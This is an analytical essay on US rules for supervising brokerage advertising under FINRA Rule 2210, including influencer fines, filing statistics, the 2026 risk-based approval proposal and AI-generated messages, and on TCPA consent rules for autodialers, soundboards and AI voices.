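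M1 Finance paid influencers for social media posts that appeared between January 2020 and April 2023. According to Finovate's *M1 Finance Receives FINRA Fine for Misleading Social Posts*, there were about 1,700 influencers, and M1 did not review or approve their content before they posted it. Because M1 had paid for the posts, they were its own retail communications, and a principal should have approved each one. M1 also failed to keep copies of them.

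Some of the errors were easy to spot. An analysis on JD Supra quotes an influencer who claimed that anyone who opens a Roth IRA (a retirement account) in their 20s "will become a millionaire by the time they're 60". A principal could have checked this with a calculator. Even with a 7% return every year, which nobody can guarantee, a 29-year-old who contributed $6,000 a year would have about $612,000 at 60.

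Other posts left out important facts. The law firm Troutman describes influencers who praised the low rates and flexible repayment of M1's margin loans, which let customers borrow against their investments. They did not mention that the rates could change, or explain the maintenance requirements, under which borrowers may have to add money if their investments fall in value. A reader would have needed to understand margin loans already to notice these omissions, but a qualified principal should have caught them.

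The number of influencers does not excuse the failure. If each had posted once and a principal had spent 10 minutes on each post, the review would have taken about 283 hours, or 7 hours a month over the 40 months. With ten posts each, it would have taken 71 hours a month, a little under half of a full-time job. At $100 an hour, even the larger workload would have cost about $283,000, a third of the fine. But a firm that put the chance of such a fine below one in three could still have expected to save money by skipping the review.

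Cobra Trading, a Texas brokerage, reached what Troutman calls a "nearly identical" settlement in April 2024. It had paid only 17 influencers over four years, so the volume of posts is an even less convincing explanation for not checking them. Cobra had given the influencers selling points to use, but it still needed to check the finished posts, because an influencer can turn an accurate point about low fees into a claim that trading is free.

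In March 2025, FINRA fined two Robinhood brokerages a total of $26 million for many violations. One was that Robinhood Financial had failed to reasonably supervise and keep paid influencers' posts, some of which were misleading. Much of the case concerned other matters, such as weak checks for money laundering, so the total is a poor guide to what a firm would be fined for unsupervised posts alone.

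Firms can avoid some of these problems by fixing the wording in advance. M1's undated affiliate terms refer to a compliance review and forbid partners to alter approved images and videos without written permission. This restriction matters because an approval covers only the version the principal saw.

In the M1 case, there was no approval step. The case is good evidence that misleading claims go out when nobody checks them, but it doesn't show how many of those claims a principal would have stopped.

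### Messages outside the firm's systems

A principal cannot review a message that the firm does not have. In December 2021, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because it had not kept business messages that employees sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email over almost three years. The firm admitted the facts. The employees included managing directors and senior supervisors, some of whom were responsible for enforcing the rules they broke.

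In September 2022, the SEC announced that 16 Wall Street firms had agreed to pay a total of more than $1.1 billion in settlements over similar conduct.

The SEC charged these firms with failing to keep records and supervise their staff, not with skipping approval before use. Many of the messages would not have needed approval because they were between colleagues or went to a few people outside the firm. We can therefore learn little from these cases about how well principals approve advertisements, but they are strong evidence that staff will use channels that nobody at the firm checks.

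They do not establish why staff did so. Some may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, and others may have been answering clients who preferred WhatsApp. The motive matters when a firm chooses a remedy, because staff who use WhatsApp for convenience may switch to an approved app that works as well, but staff who are hiding something will not.

Rule 3110 addresses part of the problem. It lets a firm not count a broker's home as a branch office only if, among other conditions, she sends her electronic communications through the firm's system. But she can still use her own phone. If she promises a client a guaranteed return over WhatsApp, a principal reviewing the firm's emails won't find the message, whether the review covers 5% of them or all 1,000.

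## What approval catches, and the 2026 proposal to let firms decide when it is needed

A principal can read an advertisement carefully and still miss a fault. FINRA has some evidence of how often this happens, because its staff review the material that firms must file and send the firm a letter about each item. Regulatory Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, gives the results for mandatory filings from 2023 to 2025. FINRA staff found that 24% of the 4,501 retail communications filed before first use were noncompliant, as were 10% of the 172,898 filed afterwards.

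A principal has to approve an item before the firm files it, so these faults got past a qualified person. The failure rate is higher for material that FINRA sees before the public does, but only because of new firms.

### New firms and established firms

Firms in their first year of FINRA membership made 1,295 of the pre-use filings, and 889 of these (69%) were noncompliant. Without them, 3,206 pre-use filings remain, with roughly 190 failures, or about 6%, which is below the rate for material filed after use. (FINRA rounds the overall rate to 24%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 7%.)

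| Mandatory filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use, all | 4,501 | about 1,080 | 24% |
| Before first use, first-year firms | 1,295 | 889 | 69% |
| Before first use, self-published fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 176 | 13% |
| After first use, all | 172,898 | about 17,300 | 10% |
| After first use, investment funds | 150,295 | 14,479 | 10% |

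The new firms' principals need the same registrations as everyone else's, but the firms did so badly because they had received few letters from FINRA's staff to learn from and had to file a wider range of material. For example, a careless sentence about services on a new firm's website would count against it, while an established firm would normally never have to file that sentence.

The figures don't show which of these explanations is right. But more than two-thirds of the items needed correcting after a registered principal had approved them, so it is risky to rely on the approver's registration alone. FINRA takes the high rate as a sign that its first-year reviews are useful, which seems right whatever the cause.

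Many new firms get little of that help. Of the 339 firms that joined during the three years, only 153 filed anything under the first-year requirement, and their first filing came an average of 111 business days after they joined, when nearly half the year had passed. FINRA now proposes to start the one-year period on the date of a firm's first filing.

FINRA also proposes to relax the filing rule for fund rankings and comparisons created by the fund or companies connected with it. Firms must currently file these before use, and would instead have 10 business days after first use. FINRA considers the risk small because only 13% of these filings were noncompliant, compared with 24% of all pre-use filings. But the 24% is raised by filings from new firms, which fail more often. It is fairer to compare the rankings with other fund material, which firms already file after use and which was noncompliant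 9.6% of the time. The rankings were noncompliant about 40% more often than that material.

At the same rate, firms would publish about 59 faulty rankings a year before FINRA's staff looked at them. Even that small number of advertisements could reach many readers, and FINRA acknowledges that investors might act on false information before anyone corrects it.

### Why the failure rate does not measure approval

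Suppose the principal at each of two brokerages reviews 100 draft advertisements. At the first, 40 drafts contain a fault and the principal corrects 30 of them. At the second, 12 drafts contain a fault and the principal corrects two. Both firms then file 100 advertisements, 10 of them faulty, although the first principal caught 75% of the faulty drafts and the second caught 17%.

FINRA's staff see only the approved version, so they cannot tell these principals apart. They would need a comparison group, such as similar unapproved advertisements or the same advertisements before approval. The posts by M1's influencers went out unapproved, but they come from an enforcement case, so they are not a random sample.

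Drafts would make a good comparison group if firms kept them. FINRA could give its reviewers a random, unlabeled mix of drafts and approved versions and compare how often each fails. A few hundred extra reviews would add little work for a department that already handles about 59,000 mandatory filings a year.

FINRA also counts a filing as "noncompliant" if it is not fully compliant, whether the violation is substantive or technical. An advertisement that promises a guaranteed return and one that breaks a rule on presentation each count as one failure. FINRA's staff commonly object to misleading language, insufficient disclosure of risks and the presentation of performance. The notice doesn't break down the failures by type, so nobody outside FINRA can tell how many could have cost an investor money.

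The figures also don't describe a typical brokerage. The 593 firms in the data made an average of 299 filings each, but the median was eight. The less active half of the firms therefore contributed at most about 1% of the filings, and the 10% failure rate almost entirely reflects firms that advertise a great deal. The data exclude voluntary filings, as well as most advertisements for a firm's general services, which firms don't have to file.

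### How long a faulty advertisement stays in use

FINRA's reviews have become much faster. The notice gives these averages, in business days:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed before first use | 40 | 29 | 17 |
| Filed after first use | 38 | 25 | 15 |

In 2025, half of the pre-use reviews took 13 business days or less, but a quarter took more than about 22.

The advertisement for the municipal bond fund first ran on 4 May 2026, and the firm had to file it by 18 May. At the average speed of 2025, FINRA's letter would arrive around 9 June, five weeks after the advertisement first ran. At the speed of 2023, it would have arrived in mid-July, and the campaign was due to end on the 31st. If the principal had missed the promise of 5% a year, the faster review would have halved the time that readers were exposed to it, but only she could have kept it out of the newspaper.

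FINRA does not explain in the notice why the times fell. It says it is exploring ways to use AI to make its reviews more efficient. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference on 15 October that it already uses AI to inspect advertising videos on firms' websites, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. A firm whose filing fails can now upload a corrected version without paying a second fee.

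### What FINRA proposes

Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures setting out which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that its communications meet the content standards. Mayer Brown, in *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026), describes the proposal as one of the most significant efforts in over a decade to modernize the supervision of broker-dealers' communications.

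A firm that chose not to review every retail message before sending it would have much the same duties of training, monitoring and keeping evidence that already apply to institutional communications, and would have to show FINRA the evidence on request. The proposal also lists eight factors that firms should consider when deciding how much review a retail message needs.

The proposal would not change the content standards. A principal or supervisory analyst would still have to approve research reports for retail investors before first use. Firms could keep approving every retail communication in advance, and FINRA expects that some may find this cheaper than designing a new system.

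A principal would also still have to approve an item before the firm filed it with FINRA. This protection is limited, because the firm can file up to 10 business days after first use. If this were the only remaining condition and the firm's procedures allowed it, the bond fund advertisement could run from 4 May and a principal could approve it on 18 May.

The proposal would remove the automatic exceptions for interactive posts and non-promotional messages, since each firm would decide for itself whether these need approval. A brokerage can now rely on an exception to send a plain market summary without approval, but under the proposal it would need written procedures that justify doing so. The change would therefore loosen the rule but might not reduce the paperwork, at least at first.

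FINRA would also delete several specific requirements for retail communications that recommend a security, including one that makes the firm disclose whether the person who prepared the message has a financial interest in that security. FINRA would rely instead on the general ban on misleading communications. That ban would presumably still require firms to disclose conflicts that matter, but a principal can check a list of required disclosures more easily than she can notice an important omission.

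### Applying the eight factors

Suppose a brokerage pays a popular video maker to promote a leveraged exchange-traded fund that aims to return twice an index's daily gain or loss. He says, "This fund made 30% last month. Buy it through my link." The same week, the firm announces on its website that its Denver office will close at noon on 24 December.

| Factor | Influencer's video | Office-hours notice |
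|---|---|---|
| Nature and complexity of the product, and familiarity with it | Complex, and he doesn't understand it | No product |
| Qualifications and experience of whoever prepared it | A paid entertainer with no securities registration | An office manager who knows the hours |
| Whether it recommends or promotes something | Tells viewers to buy | No |
| Whether it promotes an affiliate's or another company's product | Another company runs the fund | No |
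| Whether it seems tailored to an audience or person | Made for followers who are new to investing | No |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | Last month's return | None |
| Medium and method of distribution | A short video that viewers can share | A page on the firm's website |
| History of problems | FINRA objected to an earlier video | None |

Each of these factors is a reason for a principal to watch the video before it is posted. A qualified principal would know that the fund can lose money even when the index does not. If the index falls 10% one day and rises 11.1% the next, it returns to its starting level, but the fund falls 20% and then rises 22.2%, leaving it down 2.2%. Few viewers will work this out, and many may have no adviser to tell them. NASAA (2026), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, cites research in which investors inclined to follow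 influencers gave cost as a reason for preferring social media to professional advice.

No factor suggests that a principal should approve the office-hours notice. But the present rule already leads to the same results as the factors for both the notice and the paid video. It requires approval of the video because the video is a promotional retail communication of the firm, and it doesn't require approval of the notice because the notice promotes nothing.

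The proposal would matter more for messages in between, such as a trading app advertisement that reads "Open an account in five minutes." A principal must approve it today because it promotes a service, but it concerns a simple product and contains no performance figures. Under the proposal, one firm could require a principal's approval while another published it without review, and both might be following reasonable procedures. FINRA doesn't assign weights to the factors or set a score above which a message needs approval.

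FINRA also does not explain whether one factor, tailoring a message to one person, makes approval more or less necessary. An email that mentions a client's own savings resembles personal advice, which is a reason for more care, but a mistake in it reaches only that client.

The proposal would deal fairly well with the AI tool that writes 400 differently worded emails recommending one bond fund. Retail communications and correspondence would have similar supervisory standards, so the firm could decide how to supervise the emails without first settling which category they belong to. It would decide whether they were risky enough to need approval, and rewording them would no longer be a way to avoid approval. The 25-recipient threshold would still matter for filing, because the filing rules cover only retail communications.

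### AI as a reason for the change

FINRA's reasons for dropping the uniform requirement include the difficulty of classifying AI-generated messages and their potential speed and volume. If a tool wrote 2,000 different promotional emails a day and a principal spent a minute on each, reading them would take about 33 hours, more than four people could do in a full working day.

Approval would still be useful at that volume. Suppose 1% of the emails contain a fault and principals catch three-quarters of the faults they read. They would stop 15 faulty emails a day and miss five. If their time costs $100 an hour, the firm would pay about $220 for each faulty email stopped. That is too much for correcting the name of a client's home town, but it might be a low price for stopping a promise that a retired client's savings cannot fall in value. High volume is therefore a better reason to require approval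 for selected messages than to require it for none.

It is also unclear how many such emails brokerages send, and FINRA's notice gives no count of AI-generated communications. *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), a summary of FINRA's guidance by the consultancy iason, reports that FINRA has observed firms using generative AI mainly to improve efficiency, especially in internal processes. This could change quickly. National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* reports that many firms have recently announced new AI tools for employees and customers, some of them built on AI agents.

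FINRA's guidance on AI has mostly applied existing duties to new tools. Regulatory Notice 24-09, a June 2024 reminder on generative AI, told firms that they needed a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to their business. FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 covered generative AI in more detail. It suggested that firms set up a governance process for developing and deploying the tools, manage the risk of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), protect data, and keep monitoring whether the tools perform as expected.

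FINRA sets no acceptable error rate, so a compliance officer could follow this advice and still not know whether to deploy a tool that overstates a fund's returns in 3 of 1,000 test emails. This leaves room for judgment about different products, but two firms could get the same test results from the same tool and reach opposite conclusions.

At the October conference, Randich said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". IT Brew reported that he told firms to keep people involved where appropriate and to make sure someone is accountable for the results, which he said would matter more with AI agents because they are more autonomous. He did not say that a person should approve each of an agent's messages, and someone can be accountable for a system without reading everything it writes.

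### What firms and regulators replied

Brokerages had been asking for this change for some time. In June 2025, commenters were urging FINRA to take a risk-based approach to advertising approvals, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BDs Demand a Revamp of These FINRA Rules* (2025). The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), an industry trade body, also asked when Rule 2210 applies to messages clearly unrelated to a firm's securities business. In its own letter, SIFMA (2025) welcomed FINRA's wider rule review.

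In the notice, FINRA cites 26 letters from 2025 as examples of letters that made recommendations or raised concerns about Rule 2210. Most came from firms and their trade associations. Only PIABA's *Comment Letter Regarding FINRA Regulatory Notice 25-04* (2025) came from an organization whose stated purpose is to promote the interests of investors. People who have to get approvals are better placed to notice the burden of approvals than the harm they prevent, though the industry's complaints may still be right.

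Several replies to the 2026 proposal object to reviewing all communications in the same way. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* draws on experience of reviewing communications and supports a more risk-based framework. *Matt Collins Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* also generally supports the proposal. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) argues that the approval requirement dates from a time when firms produced a countable number of separate pieces, and that applying it to everything gives routine messages as much attention as risky ones.

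ICFDT is right that a principal has to approve the routine messages too, but she does not have to spend as long on them. Rule 2210 doesn't set a minimum reading time, so she could spend 30 seconds on the trading app advertisement and an hour on the leveraged fund video. Approval would still delay messages, which may matter more to a firm than her time does. A broker who wants to comment on this morning's interest rate decision may have to wait until the principal is free.

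ICFDT also cites the 172,898 filings as evidence of volume. All the mandatory filings, spread over three years and 593 firms, average about 100 a year per firm, or two a week. A principal who spent half an hour on each would need 50 hours a year. The workload is larger than this because some firms file far more than the average, and firms also produce retail communications they need not file. But the filing data alone do not show that principals are overwhelmed.

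State regulators were more wary. When FINRA began its review, NASAA (2025) argued that any modernization of the rules should be "narrow and targeted" and put investor protection first. On 14 September 2026, three days after comments on the proposal closed, *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reported that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how broker-dealers use social media and AI to communicate with the public.

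Such caution is justified because the firm that profits from an advertisement would also decide whether anyone had to check it. Principals already have a conflict of interest when they approve their employer's advertisements, but the current rule at least requires them to review the material. Under the proposal, a firm could classify its most profitable campaigns as low risk, and FINRA might discover this only at an examination or after a complaint. FINRA could act against an obvious abuse because procedures must be "reasonably designed", but a borderline classification would be much harder to challenge because the factors are flexible.

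FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection because the content standards would remain, firms would still be responsible for meeting them, and principals could concentrate on the riskier messages. This may all be true, but FINRA has no measurement of how many faults approval currently stops, so it cannot estimate how many more would reach investors if firms approved fewer messages.

### Supervising the system that writes the messages

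ICFDT wants FINRA to settle whose qualifications count when software writes a message. The second of the eight factors concerns the qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, and an AI tool has neither in the relevant sense. ICFDT proposes looking instead at the reviewer of record, the person recorded as having reviewed the message. FINRA suggests that firms may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise, validate or review the tool.

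Reviewing emails and validating the tool that sends them are different jobs. A reviewer of record who understands municipal bonds can correct an email about them if she reads it. If the tool sends 2,000 emails a day and she reads 20, her knowledge does little to improve the other 1,980. Someone who validates the tool can affect all 2,000, but only by finding its faults in advance.

A data scientist who works on financial models argued in a personal reply to the notice that firms should concentrate on that kind of control. Reviewing a draft makes sense when a person writes the advertisement, but when a model drafts thousands, reading one shows very little about the rest, so the firm should instead be able to demonstrate that it controls the system. He would have firms follow the way banks already supervise software whose errors could be costly. The firm would test the tool for the faults that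 Rule 2210 forbids before using it, and keep checking its output afterwards. A person would review high-risk messages, and the firm would check a sample of the rest. People independent of the sales desk would assess the tool and document its known weaknesses, so that FINRA's examiners could evaluate the controls directly.

A firm needs a large test to show that its tool rarely breaks the rules. Suppose it gives the tool 300 realistic requests, and none of the resulting emails promises a guaranteed return. A tool that made such promises in 1% of emails would still pass this test about 5% of the time, so the firm can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. But at 2,000 emails a day, a rate just under 1% would mean nearly 20 unlawful promises daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 test emails with no such promise.

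No principal will read 30,000 test emails, so the firm would have to use software to check most of them and have people check a sample of the software's decisions. The results would apply only to the version of the tool it tested, and only to the extent that the test requests resembled real ones. If the supplier updates the model or a manager adds "sound more confident" to its instructions, the firm should test it again.

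Despite these difficulties, the firm can plant faults to test how many a reviewer or checking software finds, which approval records do not show.

The proposal would not require this kind of evidence. A firm would have to prove that it had followed its procedures, which it could do with training records and a log of the messages it sampled, without measuring how many faulty messages went out. FINRA could improve the rule by requiring any firm that stops approving a category of messages in advance to have a principal read a random sample after they are sent and record the failure rate. If some firms also kept approving a randomly chosen half of that category in advance, that half would provide the comparison group missing from the 2023–2025 data.

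For some automated messages, even sampling may be excessive. FINRA asked commenters about the difficulty of supervising and keeping records of account balances, price alerts, order updates and similar notices generated by software. The wording of a price alert is fixed and the number comes from a data feed, so a firm would do better to test the feed than to have a principal read the alerts.

### After the comment period

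The notice only requested comment, so FINRA would still have to file a formal proposal with the SEC. On 15 October 2026, the SEC decided to allow some projected performance under a separate amendment, which did not change the approval requirement.

That amendment gives a rough idea of how long the SEC might take. It published FINRA's filing in late February 2026 and approved it in mid-October, a little under eight months later. At that pace, if the SEC published a filing on pre-use approval in January 2027, it would approve the change around September. Firms would still have to follow the present rule until FINRA put the new one into effect. A more controversial change could easily take longer.

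On 23 October, the SEC's examinations staff released their priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI is consistent with their supervisory duties and whether their controls match what they tell investors. A brokerage that advertises that "a licensed professional reviews every message our AI sends" should therefore be able to name that professional and should give her enough time to read the messages.

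## Deciding which calls and texts need consent

Whether a principal must approve a brokerage's message depends mainly on the message's audience and what it promotes. The need for consent under the TCPA depends instead on the caller's equipment, the voice the recipient will hear and the kind of number being called.

Under the U.S. Code, a call to a mobile phone needs consent if it uses either an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. For a call to a home line, only the artificial or prerecorded voice triggers this requirement. A company can therefore autodial a home line without consent, as long as a live person speaks when someone answers and the do-not-call rules allow the call.

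One phone can fall under both the mobile phone rule and the residential line rule. In the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), nobody disputed that an Arizona man's mobile phone was also his residential line. The FCC may exempt some calls to residential lines. For instance, a tax-exempt nonprofit may make up to three recorded calls to a residential line in any 30-day period without consent if it honours requests to stop.

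The separate do-not-call rules apply whatever equipment or voice the seller uses. They cover marketing to numbers on a national registry, and marketing by a company to people who have told it to stop. A salesperson who dials a registered number by hand to sell a holiday breaks these rules unless an exception applies, such as the person's permission or an existing business relationship with the seller.

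### What counts as an autodialer

The marketer in the opening example sent 3,000 texts with an autodialer. Few marketers today would be using one in the legal sense, because the Supreme Court read the definition of "autodialer" narrowly in 2021.

The TCPA's definition of an autodialer depends on whether the equipment can "store or produce" numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". A random generator makes up numbers, while a sequential one counts through them, for example from 555-0000 to 555-9999. A machine that dials that whole range will ring all 10,000 lines, including any that belong to hospitals, without anyone knowing whose they are. It can also tie up several lines at one business at once, which the TCPA separately forbids autodialers to do.

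In *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Court had to decide which verbs the phrase about the number generator modifies. Facebook had texted Noah Duguid to warn him that someone had tried to log in to an account linked to his number. He had no Facebook account and had never given the company his number. He said Facebook's system stored numbers and texted them automatically, but he did not claim that it generated the numbers.

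Duguid argued that the phrase modifies only "produce", so any equipment that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer. Facebook argued that it modifies "store" as well, and the Court unanimously ruled for Facebook. A phrase that follows two verbs with the same object normally applies to both. Duguid's reading would also have classified ordinary smartphones as autodialers, since they store numbers and can send automatic replies.

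The Court's reading awkwardly requires that equipment be able to store numbers "using" a number generator. The Court suggested in a footnote that a device might use a generator to choose the order in which it takes numbers from an existing list, and then store them for later. Plaintiffs relied on this footnote to argue that software that shuffles a customer list is an autodialer. The Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, rejected that argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator must create the telephone numbers themselves.

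If the marketer loads customers' numbers into a texting service and presses "send", the service is therefore probably not an autodialer, whether there are 3,000 customers or three million. Duguid had warned that a narrow definition would cause a flood of robocalls. The Court replied that the ban on artificial and prerecorded voices would remain, and that only Congress could update the definition.

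### When a person presses the button

Before *Duguid*, companies had also been trying to avoid the autodialer definition by arguing that a system might not dial automatically if a person has to launch each call.

On a "peer-to-peer" texting platform, a person sends texts one at a time, as when a campaign volunteer texts one voter and then the next. In May 2018 the P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies that provide and use these platforms, asked the FCC to clarify that the autodialer rules did not cover them. In June 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau ruled in *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* that sending a large volume of texts does not make a platform an autodialer. A platform falls outside the definition if it cannot send a text without a person "actively and affirmatively manually dialing each one".

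To pass the bureau's test, according to Kelley Drye's *Beginning of a TCPA Clean-Up*, a person must dial each number and send each message one at a time. The bureau did not accept that using such a platform evades the TCPA, reasoning that Congress did not intend the law to stop every type of call. But it did not decide whether any actual platform passed the test. JD Supra's *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling* explains that the record lacked enough information about the Alliance's own platform.

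Six consumer groups asked the full FCC to review the ruling, according to National Law Review's *FCC Bureau's P2P Declaratory Ruling Appealed*. In the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Groups Application for Review P2P* (2022), they argued that companies had created these platforms just to evade the TCPA and that the bureau had relied on unsupported claims about how much the platforms automate.

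The second objection is more serious. If an app fills in both the number and the text, the volunteer only has to tap the screen. At two seconds a tap, she could send 3,000 texts in 100 minutes without reading any of them. The ruling mentions that the platforms let senders exercise discretion over the content, but its test concerns dialing and sending, so a volunteer who never changed a word could still satisfy it.

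Call centres had a similar arrangement for voice calls. An employee called a clicker agent saw a number on a screen and clicked to launch the call. If someone answered, the system transferred the call to a colleague. Between 2016 and 2018, federal district courts in Florida, Michigan and New Jersey held that one such product, LiveVox's Human Call Initiator, was not an autodialer because it could not place a call until a clicker agent clicked.

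The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, agreed in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020). Hilton's system chose the numbers and dialed them, but an employee had to click before each call. The court considered this meaningful human involvement because the employee's choice started every call. It did not require the employee to know anything about the person she was calling or to have a reason for calling at that moment.

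In a companion case, the same court ruled for a woman who had received calls about her student loans, but only on the calls that used an artificial or prerecorded voice. For those calls, it did not matter that the equipment was not an autodialer.

Courts disagreed more about systems that send a whole batch of texts with a single click. In *Luna v. Shac* (2015), a Las Vegas club's employee uploaded telephone numbers, wrote a text, chose when to send it and clicked "send". A federal district court in California held that these steps involved enough human action that the system was not an autodialer. Three years later, in *Marks v. Crunch San Diego*, a case about a gym's promotional texts, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that somebody has to switch on any autodialer, so a person's work in setting up a batch does not stop the machine from dialing automatically.

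*Marks* has the better account of what "automatic" means. A system can dial automatically even if a person starts it, just as a washing machine runs automatically after someone turns it on. But *Marks* also held that storing numbers and dialing them automatically was enough to make a system an autodialer, and the Supreme Court rejected that holding in *Duguid*. The Court also declined to base the definition on human involvement, because all devices need some and courts would have to decide how much automation is too much.

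This made clicker agents largely unnecessary under the federal autodialer rule. A company calling from a customer list is usually outside the definition, regardless of how many times, if any, a person clicks. Human involvement may still matter under state law. Florida's telemarketing statute applies to automated systems for the "selection and dialing" of numbers, so a company there may want to show that a person selected or dialed them.

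### When a person plays a recording

The other half of the TCPA's rule for mobile phones depends on what the recipient hears, and a person's involvement has mattered much less there. The longest argument about it concerned soundboards and began under a different rule.

A soundboard is software that lets a call-centre worker play recorded clips instead of speaking. She listens to the person she has called and clicks a reply, such as "I understand" or "This will only take a minute". Companies used it to give workers with strong accents a voice that customers would find familiar, and to make sure every customer heard an approved script.

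The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has its own Telemarketing Sales Rule, which forbids sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message unless the recipient has agreed in writing. In 2009 a soundboard company asked FTC staff whether this covered its calls. It said that one worker stayed on throughout each call, heard everything the customer said, and could interrupt the recordings to speak in her own voice. The staff replied that, on those facts, the rule did not apply because the calls were nearly the same as ordinary conversations.

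The staff withdrew this advice in November 2016. They had received complaints from people who could not get a sensible answer to their questions, and evidence that some workers were handling several calls at once. Those workers could not listen to every call, which undermined the main fact behind the 2009 letter. The staff also concluded that the rule covers soundboard calls even if each worker handles only one at a time, because the calls deliver prerecorded messages, which the rule forbids. Companies had six months to comply.

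The Soundboard Association, an industry group, sued. In April 2018, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case. The majority held that courts can review only an agency's final decisions, and that the letter was staff advice the FTC's commissioners could still overrule. The court therefore never decided whether the staff had read the rule correctly. The dissenting judge thought it unfair to deny review to an industry that FTC staff had told to change its business by a fixed date.

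In December 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau also concluded that soundboard calls need consent under the TCPA because they use a prerecorded voice, even though a person chooses each clip.

A soundboard worker may make dozens of decisions in a single call, far more than a clicker agent, but her calls still fell under the prerecorded-call rules because the recipient heard a recording. The autodialer rules instead cover calls that a machine dials, so a clicker agent can change a call's category by launching it.

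### When a live person speaks first

Whether a message needs consent can depend on when its recording plays, at least in the western states. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard a text that included a video message from Ivanka Trump. The video downloaded to his phone automatically but would not play until he tapped it. He sued, arguing that the committee had used a prerecorded voice without his consent.

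The Ninth Circuit ruled against Howard 2–1 in January 2026. The statute forbids a caller to "make" or "initiate" a call using a prerecorded voice, and the majority read those words as covering only how a call begins. Howard's message began silently, and he chose whether to hear the rest. The majority compared this to a live caller asking whether the recipient would like to hear a recording, which would also be lawful without consent because the recipient would not have to listen to a machine on answering. Under a broader reading, the majority argued, a business that phoned a customer and put him on hold could break the law by playing a song with vocals.

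Judge Rawlinson dissented, objecting that the majority had effectively added the word "begin" to the statute. The video arrived as part of the text, and she thought Howard had alleged everything the law required. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had supported Howard, criticised the decision in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026).

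The majority's reading fits the verbs in the statute, and the hold music example is a real problem for the broader reading. But callers could exploit the majority's reading. A worker could ask, "Hi, may I play you a short message?" 300 times a day, and none of those calls would need consent under the voice rule. Because someone has to be there to ask, these calls would cost more than fully recorded ones, which is some protection. The practice would also satisfy only the TCPA. The FTC's rule covers sales calls that deliver a prerecorded message, and its staff did not make an exception for soundboard calls in which a worker could speak first.

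### Voices generated by AI

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA, so the consent rules for recordings also apply to them. The FCC refused to exempt software said to be equivalent to a live agent, although a modern system can converse much better than a soundboard.

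Suppose a company's AI agent plans to phone 3,000 customers on their mobiles, and an employee must click "approve" before each call. She is in effect a clicker agent. Her clicks might help the company if the autodialer were the only issue, but the customers would still hear an artificial voice, so the company still needs their consent.

If she instead stayed on the line, introduced herself and asked each customer whether he would speak to an AI assistant, the company could argue that *Howard* put the calls outside the voice rule. At 20 seconds each, the introductions would take nearly 17 hours. The argument would be risky even in the western states, because *Howard* concerned a video in a text and the court mentioned live introductions only as a comparison.

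The artificial-voice rule depends on what the recipient hears, regardless of who wrote the words. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that a "voice" must be audible, so a text does not trigger the rule just because an AI agent wrote it. But a man who has lost his speech and types his words for a synthetic voice to read aloud could need consent to call a mobile phone, even if he dials the number himself.

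The FCC tried to address such calls in a proposal it adopted in August 2024. The proposal would have protected people with disabilities who use AI to speak on the telephone from liability under the TCPA (Federal Register, 2024). It would also have required callers to disclose that a call was AI-generated and to tell people about their use of AI when asking for consent.

The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" was broad. JD Supra's *FCC Proposes AI-Generated Robocall* quotes it as including calls that use machine learning or large language models to produce a voice or a text. JD Supra expected the definition to be harder to apply to texts. If a salesperson asks a chatbot for a friendlier version of a text, changes two words and sends it, the definition could cover the message even though she has read and approved it. The definition was limited to outbound calls, so it would not have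 covered an AI system that answers a company's telephone.

Even some consumer advocates thought the consent part went too far. In EPIC's *APA Comments*, three groups that had filed comments with 22 other organisations repeated their view that many calls using generative AI do not need additional explicit consent. Their objection to an extra layer of consent for AI is compatible with keeping the consent that the TCPA already requires for artificial voices.

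The FCC took comments until 25 October 2024 and does not appear to have turned the proposal into a rule since. On 28 October 2025, its three commissioners instead unanimously approved a proposal to simplify or eliminate several TCPA rules (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025, *Look Who's Calling*). The changes under consideration include deleting the rule on abandoned calls and changing the telephone number that a recorded message must give. The February 2024 ruling therefore remains the FCC's main statement on AI voices. It requires consent but does not specifically require the caller to say that the voice is AI.

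### Courts are no longer bound by the FCC

That ruling carries less weight in court than it did when the FCC issued it. For years, many federal courts treated the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as binding in private lawsuits. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*.

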